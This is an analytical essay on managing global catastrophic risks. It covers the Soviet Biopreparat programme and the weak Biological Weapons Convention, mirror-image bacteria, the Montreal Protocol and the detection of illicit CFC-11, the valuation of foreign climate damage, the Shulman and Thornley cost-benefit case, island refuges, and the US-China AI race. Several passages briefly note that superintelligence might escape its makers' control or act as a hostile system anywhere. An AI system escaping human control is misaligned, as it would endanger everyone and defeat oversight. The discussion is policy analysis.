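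### The defectors and the admission of 1992

Proof of the programme's purpose came from people who had run it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments then protested privately, and Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the cover story, according to documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth. Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later called himself Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992.

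Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, became president of Russia in 1991. In 1992 he banned the programme and acknowledged that it had existed. That May a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the Sverdlovsk epidemic. Russia promised to let British and American experts visit its civilian sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and the experts never got into the main military laboratories.

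Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, call the situation since then "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think Russia may have kept parts of the programme, but allow that the truth may be better than people fear. Since 2021, the US State Department has stated outright that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

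### Cover for cheating, and fear of cheating

The United States gave up its biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, for reasons that would have held without it. The Soviet Union had worked on such weapons since the 1920s and would probably have continued anyway. Signing the convention made the Soviet Union look respectable, and its diplomats could answer accusations by pointing to the signature. But the convention also forced the Soviet Union to hide the programme inside civilian institutes, and gave the American and British governments a legal basis for their protests in 1990. The convention probably did little to help or hinder the Soviet military, and its lack of inspectors mattered more than any of its provisions.

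Many people in Moscow seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too, though this belief is hard to separate from propaganda. The Soviet government had been accusing the United States of using biological weapons since 1949, most famously in the Korean War. Leitenberg calls all of those accusations fabrications in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). But the Soviets also had real grounds for suspicion. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme claimed that biological weapons could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Nixon's order left room for research on offence, and in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had defied it by keeping a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

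Wampler thinks revelations like this one probably helped motivate the Soviet programme. They cannot explain the decision to expand it, which came four years before the Senate hearings, but they may have silenced doubters later.

American intelligence fed Soviet leaders false stories that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons after 1969. Garthoff (2000), a former American diplomat, asked in *Polyakov's Run*, his account of the deception, whether the people behind it had been "a little too clever". Leitenberg and Zilinskas write that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). They say "may" because the Soviet military's records are closed. If they are right, American deceit partly caused the security dilemma, and there were no Soviet inspectors in American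 laboratories to discover that the stories were false.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

After the Soviet admission, the convention's members tried to add the inspectors it lacked. From 1995 to 2001 a group in Geneva worked on a protocol of about 200 pages that would have required governments to declare their biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new international organization would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites. A state that suspected another of breaking the convention could have asked for an investigation of a particular site or an unusual outbreak. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the protocol, and in December it tried to end the group's mandate, which halted that year's review conference.

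Wampler lists the administration's reasons: it doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and it wanted to protect defensive research and companies' confidential information. The doubt about verification was the most serious. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and operators can clean it before inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors rely on accounting for quantities of material, which is of little use for organisms because they multiply.

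UN inspectors in Iraq after the Gulf War had much greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit, in 1995, that it had made biological weapons. They succeeded largely because Iraq could not account for supplies far beyond what its hospitals needed. Determined inspectors with strong powers can therefore uncover a hidden programme, but it is much less clear whether short, announced visits to declared sites would.

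American officials therefore worried that a government that cheated successfully could use a clean report to deflect suspicion, and that others might lower their guard. Supporters of the protocol answered that cheaters could already deflect suspicion. Nobody could demand entry to Sverdlovsk in 1979, whereas under the protocol a Soviet refusal would have been evidence of cheating. The investigations were the protocol's best feature, and the Americans objected mainly to the visits.

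Drug companies feared that visitors would learn valuable production methods, and military officials feared that an enemy would learn which diseases American defences could not stop. Critics suspected another motive. In September 2001 *New York Times* reporters revealed secret American projects that the government called defensive but some experts thought came close to breaking the convention. A few weeks later somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory.

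### Why chemical weapons have inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention followed the biological one by two decades, and its negotiators gave it what the earlier treaty lacked.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Declarations | Annual reports, which many states skip | Compulsory reports on weapons and on industrial use of listed chemicals |
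| Inspections | None | Routine visits to military and industrial sites, and short-notice visits on request |
| Permanent staff | A handful, in Geneva | Several hundred, in The Hague |

Inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023. Chemical weapons have been easier to control than biological ones partly because an army needs them by the tonne and their ingredients are specific substances that companies buy, sell and record. Chemical manufacturers also helped to design inspection rules that protected their secrets, partly to avoid trade restrictions, while the American drug industry lobbied against the biological protocol.

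Inspectors did not stop all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and kept some back, and investigators later blamed its air force for further gas attacks. International laboratories confirmed that a nerve agent had poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018, and Britain blamed Russia for the attack. In both cases investigators established facts that the accused government disputed, but Russia's veto in the Security Council limited what anyone could do about them.

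The biological convention has no comparable way to establish facts. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and brought the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

### The working group in 2026

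The convention's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty, "including possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). The American position has also shifted. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system for verification.

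The group finished its ninth session on 21 August 2026. The secretariat counted about 93.5 per cent of the draft report as agreed or close to it, according to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a CBW Events report from Geneva by the long-time observer Richard Guthrie. That figure overstates the progress of the negotiations. On compliance, delegates have agreed on most of a list of subjects that future talks about verification might cover, but not on whether there should be inspections.

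The two proposed bodies closest to agreement would review scientific developments and organize international help. Even these depend on settling an old dispute, described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

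The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession. Alleged attacks would be easier to investigate there, but the protocol would do nothing about a secret programme like Biopreparat.

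### Mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have meanwhile begun working to prevent a biological danger from mirror-image bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the reversed molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image bacterium would be a whole living cell built from reversed molecules.

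In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against making mirror-image bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the organisms that keep bacteria in check. A mirror-image bacterium might therefore escape both, infect people, animals and plants, and spread without limit. The scientists thought that building one would take at least a decade. They asked funders not to support the work without strong evidence that it was safe, but wanted research on useful mirror-image molecules to continue. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had stopped her own work towards a mirror-image cell.

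The warning about mirror-image cells came early, and states had unusually little incentive to make them. A germ that might kill everyone is useless as a weapon to any state that wants to survive, and no industry or army yet depends on making one. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where to draw the line on research. They widely agreed that whole mirror-image cells should not be made, but were more divided over mirror-image ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. These would be valuable for making drugs but would also bring a living mirror-image cell closer. That year UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-image cells. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited the danger in its annual Doomsday Clock statement and said that the international community still had no plan to deal with it.

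The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid a state to make mirror-image bacteria as a weapon, but it would not stop a laboratory from making them for peaceful purposes. A voluntary moratorium would bind only those who accept it. Biologists adopted one in 1974, when they paused some early experiments in genetic engineering. In 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules, which most laboratories then followed. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while Biopreparat was preparing to use the same techniques to develop weapons in the Soviet Union.

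## The Montreal Protocol and the national cost-benefit test

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that phases out the industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Ozone there absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so losing it would have hurt people in every country. The treaty has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. Nobody expected a rival to win a war by secretly keeping these chemicals, as governments had feared with nuclear and biological weapons. The United States pushed hardest for the treaty. Its officials had estimated that the benefits to Americans alone would far exceed the costs, and the case for a single country to act on a global danger has rarely looked so clear.

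### The American estimates of the 1980s

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans because they are not flammable or toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift slowly upwards, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause skin cancer and cataracts. Americans used nearly half of the world's CFCs at the time. American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most aerosols. European governments were more sceptical, especially the British government, which listened to the CFC producer Imperial Chemical Industries.

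In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Within the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted deep cuts in CFCs and the White House budget office resisted them. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers broke the deadlock. The council found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, using either the EPA's cost estimates or the industry's.

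The EPA reached a similar result. The economist Scott Barrett published its figures in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, and Sunstein based his argument on them.

| Effects on the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
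| Expected ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Expected ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The estimated benefits were based on a projection that more than 5 million Americans would die of skin cancer by 2165 without controls, compared with about 200,000 if the world halved its use of CFCs. Most of those deaths were far in the future, so the total depended heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of benefits for each year of delay. At 2 per cent, a dollar of benefit in 2100 was worth about 11 cents in 1987. At 7 per cent, it was worth a twentieth of a cent. The EPA used a low rate, which Sunstein says could suggest some altruism towards future generations, though only of Americans. But the estimated benefits of acting alone were 65 times the costs, so they would have exceeded the costs even if the EPA had greatly overstated them.

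Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein in 2008, questioned whether cost-benefit analysis was reliable enough to support this argument. But Sunstein claims only that officials believed the treaty was a bargain. Other factors also influenced them. The Senate had already voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed an international freeze in 1986, after American companies had made progress on substitutes they could sell abroad. Without the economists' figures, Reagan might still have signed a treaty, though probably a weaker one.

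### Why the United States still needed other countries

According to the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained from cutting its CFCs even if no other country did, so free riding by others was not a reason to avoid making the cuts.

Acting alone, however, the United States would mostly have delayed the ozone loss, because other countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals was growing. By 2100 the loss would have been 49 per cent instead of 50. Compared with acting alone, the treaty raised the benefit to Americans by $2.2 trillion without adding to their costs, which gave the United States a strong selfish reason to bring other countries in and, if necessary, to pay them. Sunstein reports an estimate, adapted from a 1997 Canadian study, that the treaty would cost the whole world $235 billion by 2060. The two estimates are hard to compare exactly because they used different methods,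 but the United States could apparently have paid the entire global cost and still gained far more than it spent.

Other governments had less to gain from cutting CFCs, or thought they did. At Montreal the Americans wanted a 95 per cent cut and the Europeans wanted a freeze, and they settled on a 50 per cent cut by 1998. Sunstein suggests that many poorer countries had little reason to join because skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate CFCs. By then Imperial Chemical Industries had seen that it too could sell substitutes.

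### Trade limits and the fund for poorer states

Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein on how the treaty dealt with countries that did not join. If only some countries cut production, factories could move to the others. The parties therefore agreed to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, then to stop selling to them, and to refuse products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, and its losses would grow as more countries joined. South Korea, an exporter of such products, joined in 1992.

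Governments often threaten trade sanctions and then back down because the sanctions hurt their own companies. The Montreal Protocol's sanctions were easy to carry out because they protected companies that had paid for substitutes against competitors that had not.

India and China objected, fairly, that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had made over 90 per cent of the CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years before their cuts began. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for the switch to substitutes, and China and India joined the treaty within two years. Sunstein puts the early transfers at $400 million, a tiny fraction of the American gain. According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), rich countries could afford such payments because substitutes were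 available and the benefits were so large. With climate change, the people most likely to suffer are relatively poor and cannot pay the rich emitters to stop.

### How scientists found the missing CFC-11

The treaty has no inspectors like those of the IAEA, and each government reports its own production. But scientists can check the total independently, because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample. CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make foam insulation, has no natural source and lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere. Once production stopped, its concentration should have fallen at a steady and predictable rate.

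In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American weather agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, although governments were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the source was in the north, and readings in Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and people at 18 of them said they were using CFC-11.

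In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with weather records, to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which explained 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest, partly because many regions had no station close enough. China inspected its foam industry, and by 2019 emissions from the area had fallen back to their earlier level and global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes in a year.

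Nobody needed permission to enter a factory to detect the illegal production, whereas researchers had waited thirteen years to get into Sverdlovsk. But the production had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. That delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer builds up over decades, but detecting an engineered germ after a similar delay would be useless.

### The ozone layer in 2026

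The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old chemicals persist in the atmosphere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) summarizes the 2022 scientific assessment, according to which ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

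The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since the early 1990s. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September, according to NASA and NOAA findings reported in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). It grew because a strong ring of winds over the pole kept the air inside cold and isolated. The hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine as it did in 2000.

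A more lasting problem is that the treaty exempts CFCs and similar substances used as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that the assumption was wrong. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), such use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and about 3.6 per cent leaks, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

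In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to extend the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and are harmless to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*.

When the parties met in Kigali again in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for poorer countries for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Of the new total, $335 million was unspent money from earlier. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that these countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026). The parties also discussed HFC-23, a greenhouse gas whose level in the air is higher than governments'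 reports can explain, much as CFC-11's was in 2018. They asked for more analysis and voluntary data sharing, but could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations in the regions that lack them.

### Carbon dioxide and the value of foreign damage

Like ozone loss, climate change is caused by gases that affect everyone wherever they are emitted, but the costs and benefits to each country of acting are very different. The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol but rejected the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases. Sunstein attributes this difference to Kyoto's expected cost to Americans, which was estimated in prominent studies to be far greater than its benefit to them. Cutting carbon dioxide means replacing much of the energy system, and most of the damage from a country's emissions falls on people in other countries.

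Economists express that damage as the social cost of carbon, the money value of all the harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over the time it stays in the air. A regulator multiplies it by the tonnes a rule would prevent and compares the result with the rule's cost. The Obama administration counted harm anywhere in the world, and the first Trump administration counted only harm inside the United States. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, compared the two administrations' estimates in 2020. At the same 3 per cent discount rate, the global figure for a tonne emitted that year was about $50 and the domestic figure was about $7.

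Suppose a rule for power plants would cost $30 for each tonne of emissions it prevents. It would easily pass a cost-benefit test that uses the global estimate of damage per tonne and fail one that uses the domestic estimate, although both estimates come from the same climate models and science.

Later work raised the totals without changing this pattern. The Biden administration's EPA settled on $190 a tonne in 2023, mainly because it discounted future harm less and used newer damage studies. In 2018, Katharine Ricke and colleagues estimated the cost country by country and found a worldwide median of $417 a tonne, including $86 for India and $48 for the United States. By that estimate, a US analysis that counted only domestic harm would miss about nine-tenths of the total. The domestic figures are also less certain, because harm abroad can affect Americans through trade, migration and war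 in ways that the models mostly leave out.

Defenders of the global figure can appeal to American self-interest instead of altruism. If the United States uses it, that might persuade other governments to count foreign damage too, and Americans would benefit from the extra cuts. In the example of the $30 rule, each tonne prevented costs Americans $23 more than it benefits them. To make up the difference, other countries would have to respond by cutting a little over three extra tonnes for each tonne, with each extra tonne worth $7 to Americans. Whether they would is a question about how foreign governments behave, separate from the moral question of how much foreigners count.

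As of 2026, American policy counts almost none of the damage from greenhouse gas emissions. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order that disbanded the working group that estimated the social cost of carbon. That May the White House budget office told agencies to leave that cost out of their analyses unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare, on which it had based its rules for vehicles. Its main grounds were legal, but it also argued that even ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the climate by 2100. The same argument would excuse almost any single source of emissions, and it would have excused the United States from banning CFCs on its own. Even a domestic figure of $7 a ton would justify the cheapest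 emissions cuts, but an analysis that leaves out the damage can't justify any.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

A disaster that killed most people on Earth would kill most Americans too. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), argue that the United States should therefore spend much more on preventing such disasters, even if it gives no weight to foreigners or to people not yet born. They offer this as an alternative to arguments based on the value of future generations, which few voters would accept as grounds for large sacrifices.

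They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They base its likelihood on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risks over a century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Ord's first two figures are for existential catastrophe, so they somewhat understate the chance of a disaster on this scale. The three figures combined give about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk is constant. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, an average American would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying this way within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

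They then list measures that might lower the risk, including better vaccines and protective equipment, a network that monitors wastewater for new germs, and research on AI safety. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

American agencies already have a way to price such a reduction. From surveys, or from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, they estimate what citizens will pay for a little more safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is the value of a statistical life. In its simplest form the calculation is:

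*benefit = people × reduction in each person's risk of dying × value of a statistical life*

With 340 million Americans, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 expected lives. At $13 million a life, that benefit is worth about $4.4 trillion. Shulman and Thornley make less favourable assumptions to give sceptics less to object to. They use the lowest value of a life in the Department of Transportation's range, allow for survivors, and discount as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade.

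| | People | Value of a life | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Other assumptions | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of a $400 billion package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 330 million | $7 million | 0.1 | 5 in 9 die; 7% discount rate | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 330 million | $11.8 million | 0.5 | 5 in 9 die; 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
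| Simple formula, United States | 340 million | $13 million | 0.1 | All die; no discounting | $4.4 trillion | $11 |
| Simple formula, small country | 5 million | $13 million | 0.1 | All die; no discounting | $65 billion | $0.16 |

About 80 per cent of the years of life saved in the cautious version would go to Americans already alive, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if the government ignores everyone born later.

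The larger totals should be read with caution. At $13,000 for every American, children included, the simple formula implies that a family of four would pay $52,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying together. Some families would pay that, but many couldn't afford to, and agencies derived the value of a life from much smaller risks. The package actually costs about $1,200 a person, which it is easier to believe people would pay.

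### Free riding on the largest payer

On the simple formula, the United States could pay for the whole package and receive benefits worth eleven times the cost. A country of 5 million receives 16 cents in benefits for each dollar it adds. If it expects the United States to fund the package, it has no selfish reason to contribute, and it still receives protection worth $65 billion. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described the same pattern in NATO in 1966, when the largest member carried a disproportionate share of the defence burden.

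Population is only part of the reason, because the value of a statistical life also rises with income. If a country of 1.4 billion people used a value of $500,000, its estimated national benefit would be $700 billion, less than a sixth of the American figure, even though it has four times as many people. Under a national cost-benefit test, the states with the most reason to act are therefore a few rich, populous ones, which also run most of the dangerous programmes.

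Even those states will refuse some measures that would benefit the world. Shulman and Thornley give the example of one that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that share the cost. Giving up a profitable technology could cost more than $1 trillion.

Free riding can also get worse as other states do their part. In another of their examples, making laboratories safer and building a network to detect outbreaks would each halve a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. Whichever comes first reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the other then reduces it by only 0.25. Once one state has paid for safer laboratories, a second state that would otherwise have built the network may decide it is no longer worth the price.

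No country can achieve several of the measures that Shulman and Thornley recommend through its own spending. These include reviving the INF Treaty and giving the Biological Weapons Convention the power to investigate suspected breaches. The treaty and earlier attempts to strengthen the Convention failed mainly because of distrust, secrecy and rivalry, and money was a minor factor. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis also leaves out what a government hopes to gain by developing a dangerous technology first.

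### How much depends on the probabilities

Nobody can check the 0.1-percentage-point estimate against experience, since no catastrophe of this size has happened. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim clearer but gives no independent reason to believe it.

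The conclusion depends partly on the starting risk. Cutting a 1.85 per cent risk by 0.1 percentage points means removing about a twentieth of it, which seems a modest goal for $400 billion. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the same package would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut. If it still removed only a twentieth, the benefit would fall to about $65 billion on the cautious assumptions, far below the cost, and to $440 billion on the simple formula, slightly above it. The conclusion holds under moderate scepticism about Ord's estimates, but not under extreme scepticism combined with cautious values for everything else.

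More than half of the total risk comes from AI, the estimate that Shulman and Thornley call their most speculative. Without it, the risk per century falls from 17 per cent to about 8. Yet of the roughly $320 billion in spending they add up, some $300 billion is for biological defence and only $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Readers who accept the AI figure might wonder why so little of the money goes to AI. If they reject it, they have to judge the package mainly as protection against pandemics.

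That narrower case is the strongest part of the paper. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics as bad as that have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. This calculation doesn't require guessing the risk of human extinction.

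Governments do not always act on favorable cost-benefit ratios. In the 1980s, people could easily picture skin cancer, and giving up spray cans was not hard. Few voters can picture the 0.1-percentage-point change in risk, and an official who prevents a catastrophe gets no credit because nothing happens.

### Small countries that plan to survive

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, have studied what a country too small to change the global risk can do about it, including how to survive a catastrophe as well as how to prevent one. In 2020 they ranked island states by how well each could keep out an extremely deadly pandemic and maintain a functioning society. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland ranked highest. New Zealand tested part of the idea that year, when it closed its border and kept COVID-19 out for long periods.

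Boyd and Wilson later compared how 38 island countries might cope with a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail. Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu seemed the most likely to keep feeding their people. Australia scored best on many measures, but its military ties to the United States and Britain could make it a target. New Zealand exports several times the food its people need, but its only oil refinery closed in 2022, and without imported diesel it would struggle to grow and deliver that food. Boyd and Wilson want New Zealand's government to plan for this before a war, for instance by growing crops for fuel.

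Preparation of this kind avoids the free-riding problem because the country that pays gets the protection. Suppose that stores, fuel crops and border plans cost a country of 5 million people $2 billion and lower each resident's risk of dying by 0.05 percentage points. By the same formula, its residents receive a benefit of $32.5 billion. These numbers are invented, but the benefit exceeds the cost by so much that a small state weighing only its own costs and benefits would probably fund its own survival before paying into a global fund.

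An island country that prepared a refuge for its own people would also help humanity, even if its cost-benefit test left that out. If everyone else died, the islanders would be the only people left to rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think that purpose-built shelters would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because they would save so few people now alive, and suggest that governments fund them if citizens want to pay for them. Five dollars from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. An island refuge is easier to justify because it protects people who already live there.

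It does nothing for the more than 99.9 per cent of people who live elsewhere, and desperate outsiders might try to get in. Distance would also give little protection against a hostile AI system that could act anywhere. Larger powers cannot copy the idea safely either. If a nuclear state prepared its whole population to survive a nuclear war, a rival could reasonably suspect that it was preparing to start one. The Americans had the same suspicion about missile defences in 1967.

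## The argument for winning the AI race

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many people in the American government and the AI industry think the United States has to win it. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive work, because it might let the country that owns it dominate all others. Governments could not hope for such power from CFCs or mirror-image bacteria. But superintelligence might also escape its makers' control, so a government that rushed to build it for protection against a rival could endanger everyone, including its own people.

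### Why a rival's lead could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI could take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate after an attack. AI might find every submarine, track every mobile launcher, or run missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. The paper also describes smaller advantages, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure but leaves its nuclear forces alone.

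Katzke and Futerman note that being first would be decisive only under two conditions. Military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A government might still worry, because it would need to be fairly sure Fearon was right before letting a rival go first.

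Stopping alone therefore looks dangerous, because if the United States stopped and China continued, China might gain the decisive advantage and the world would still face any risks from building the technology. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that disputes this reasoning, sums it up as the belief that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse.

Some advocates add that victory by democracies would be better for humanity. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could keep a totalitarian government in power indefinitely, which could itself be an existential catastrophe. In 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

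Aschenbrenner also regarded a lead as a safety measure. A country two years ahead could spend one of those years making its system safe and still finish first, while a country one month ahead would have almost no time for this. He wanted the United States to use part of its lead this way and to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This is the strongest part of his case, because evenly matched rivals do have less room for caution. But it works only if the leader slows down, which may be difficult for a government that has told its citizens for years that it must win.

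### American policy and Amodei's proposal

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most capable people. A month later Katzke and Futerman thought the idea had not yet influenced policy much, because most American politicians wanted only a general technological lead over China.

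The second Trump administration described AI development as a race. Its 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". By September 2026, Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which reports this remark, also points out that the administration has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which a government wholly committed to a race would be unlikely to do.

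American officials also talked about AI in other ways. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines 25 American texts using the same theory of security language that Sears built on. Some government documents named an adversary and called for urgent measures. Others, such as President Biden's 2023 executive order, described wide-ranging risks and proposed regulation. Technical organizations mostly presented AI as a danger to all of humanity. Because the texts were hand-picked, they cannot show how common each view was, but they show that other views competed with the national view before the Trump administration made it official policy.

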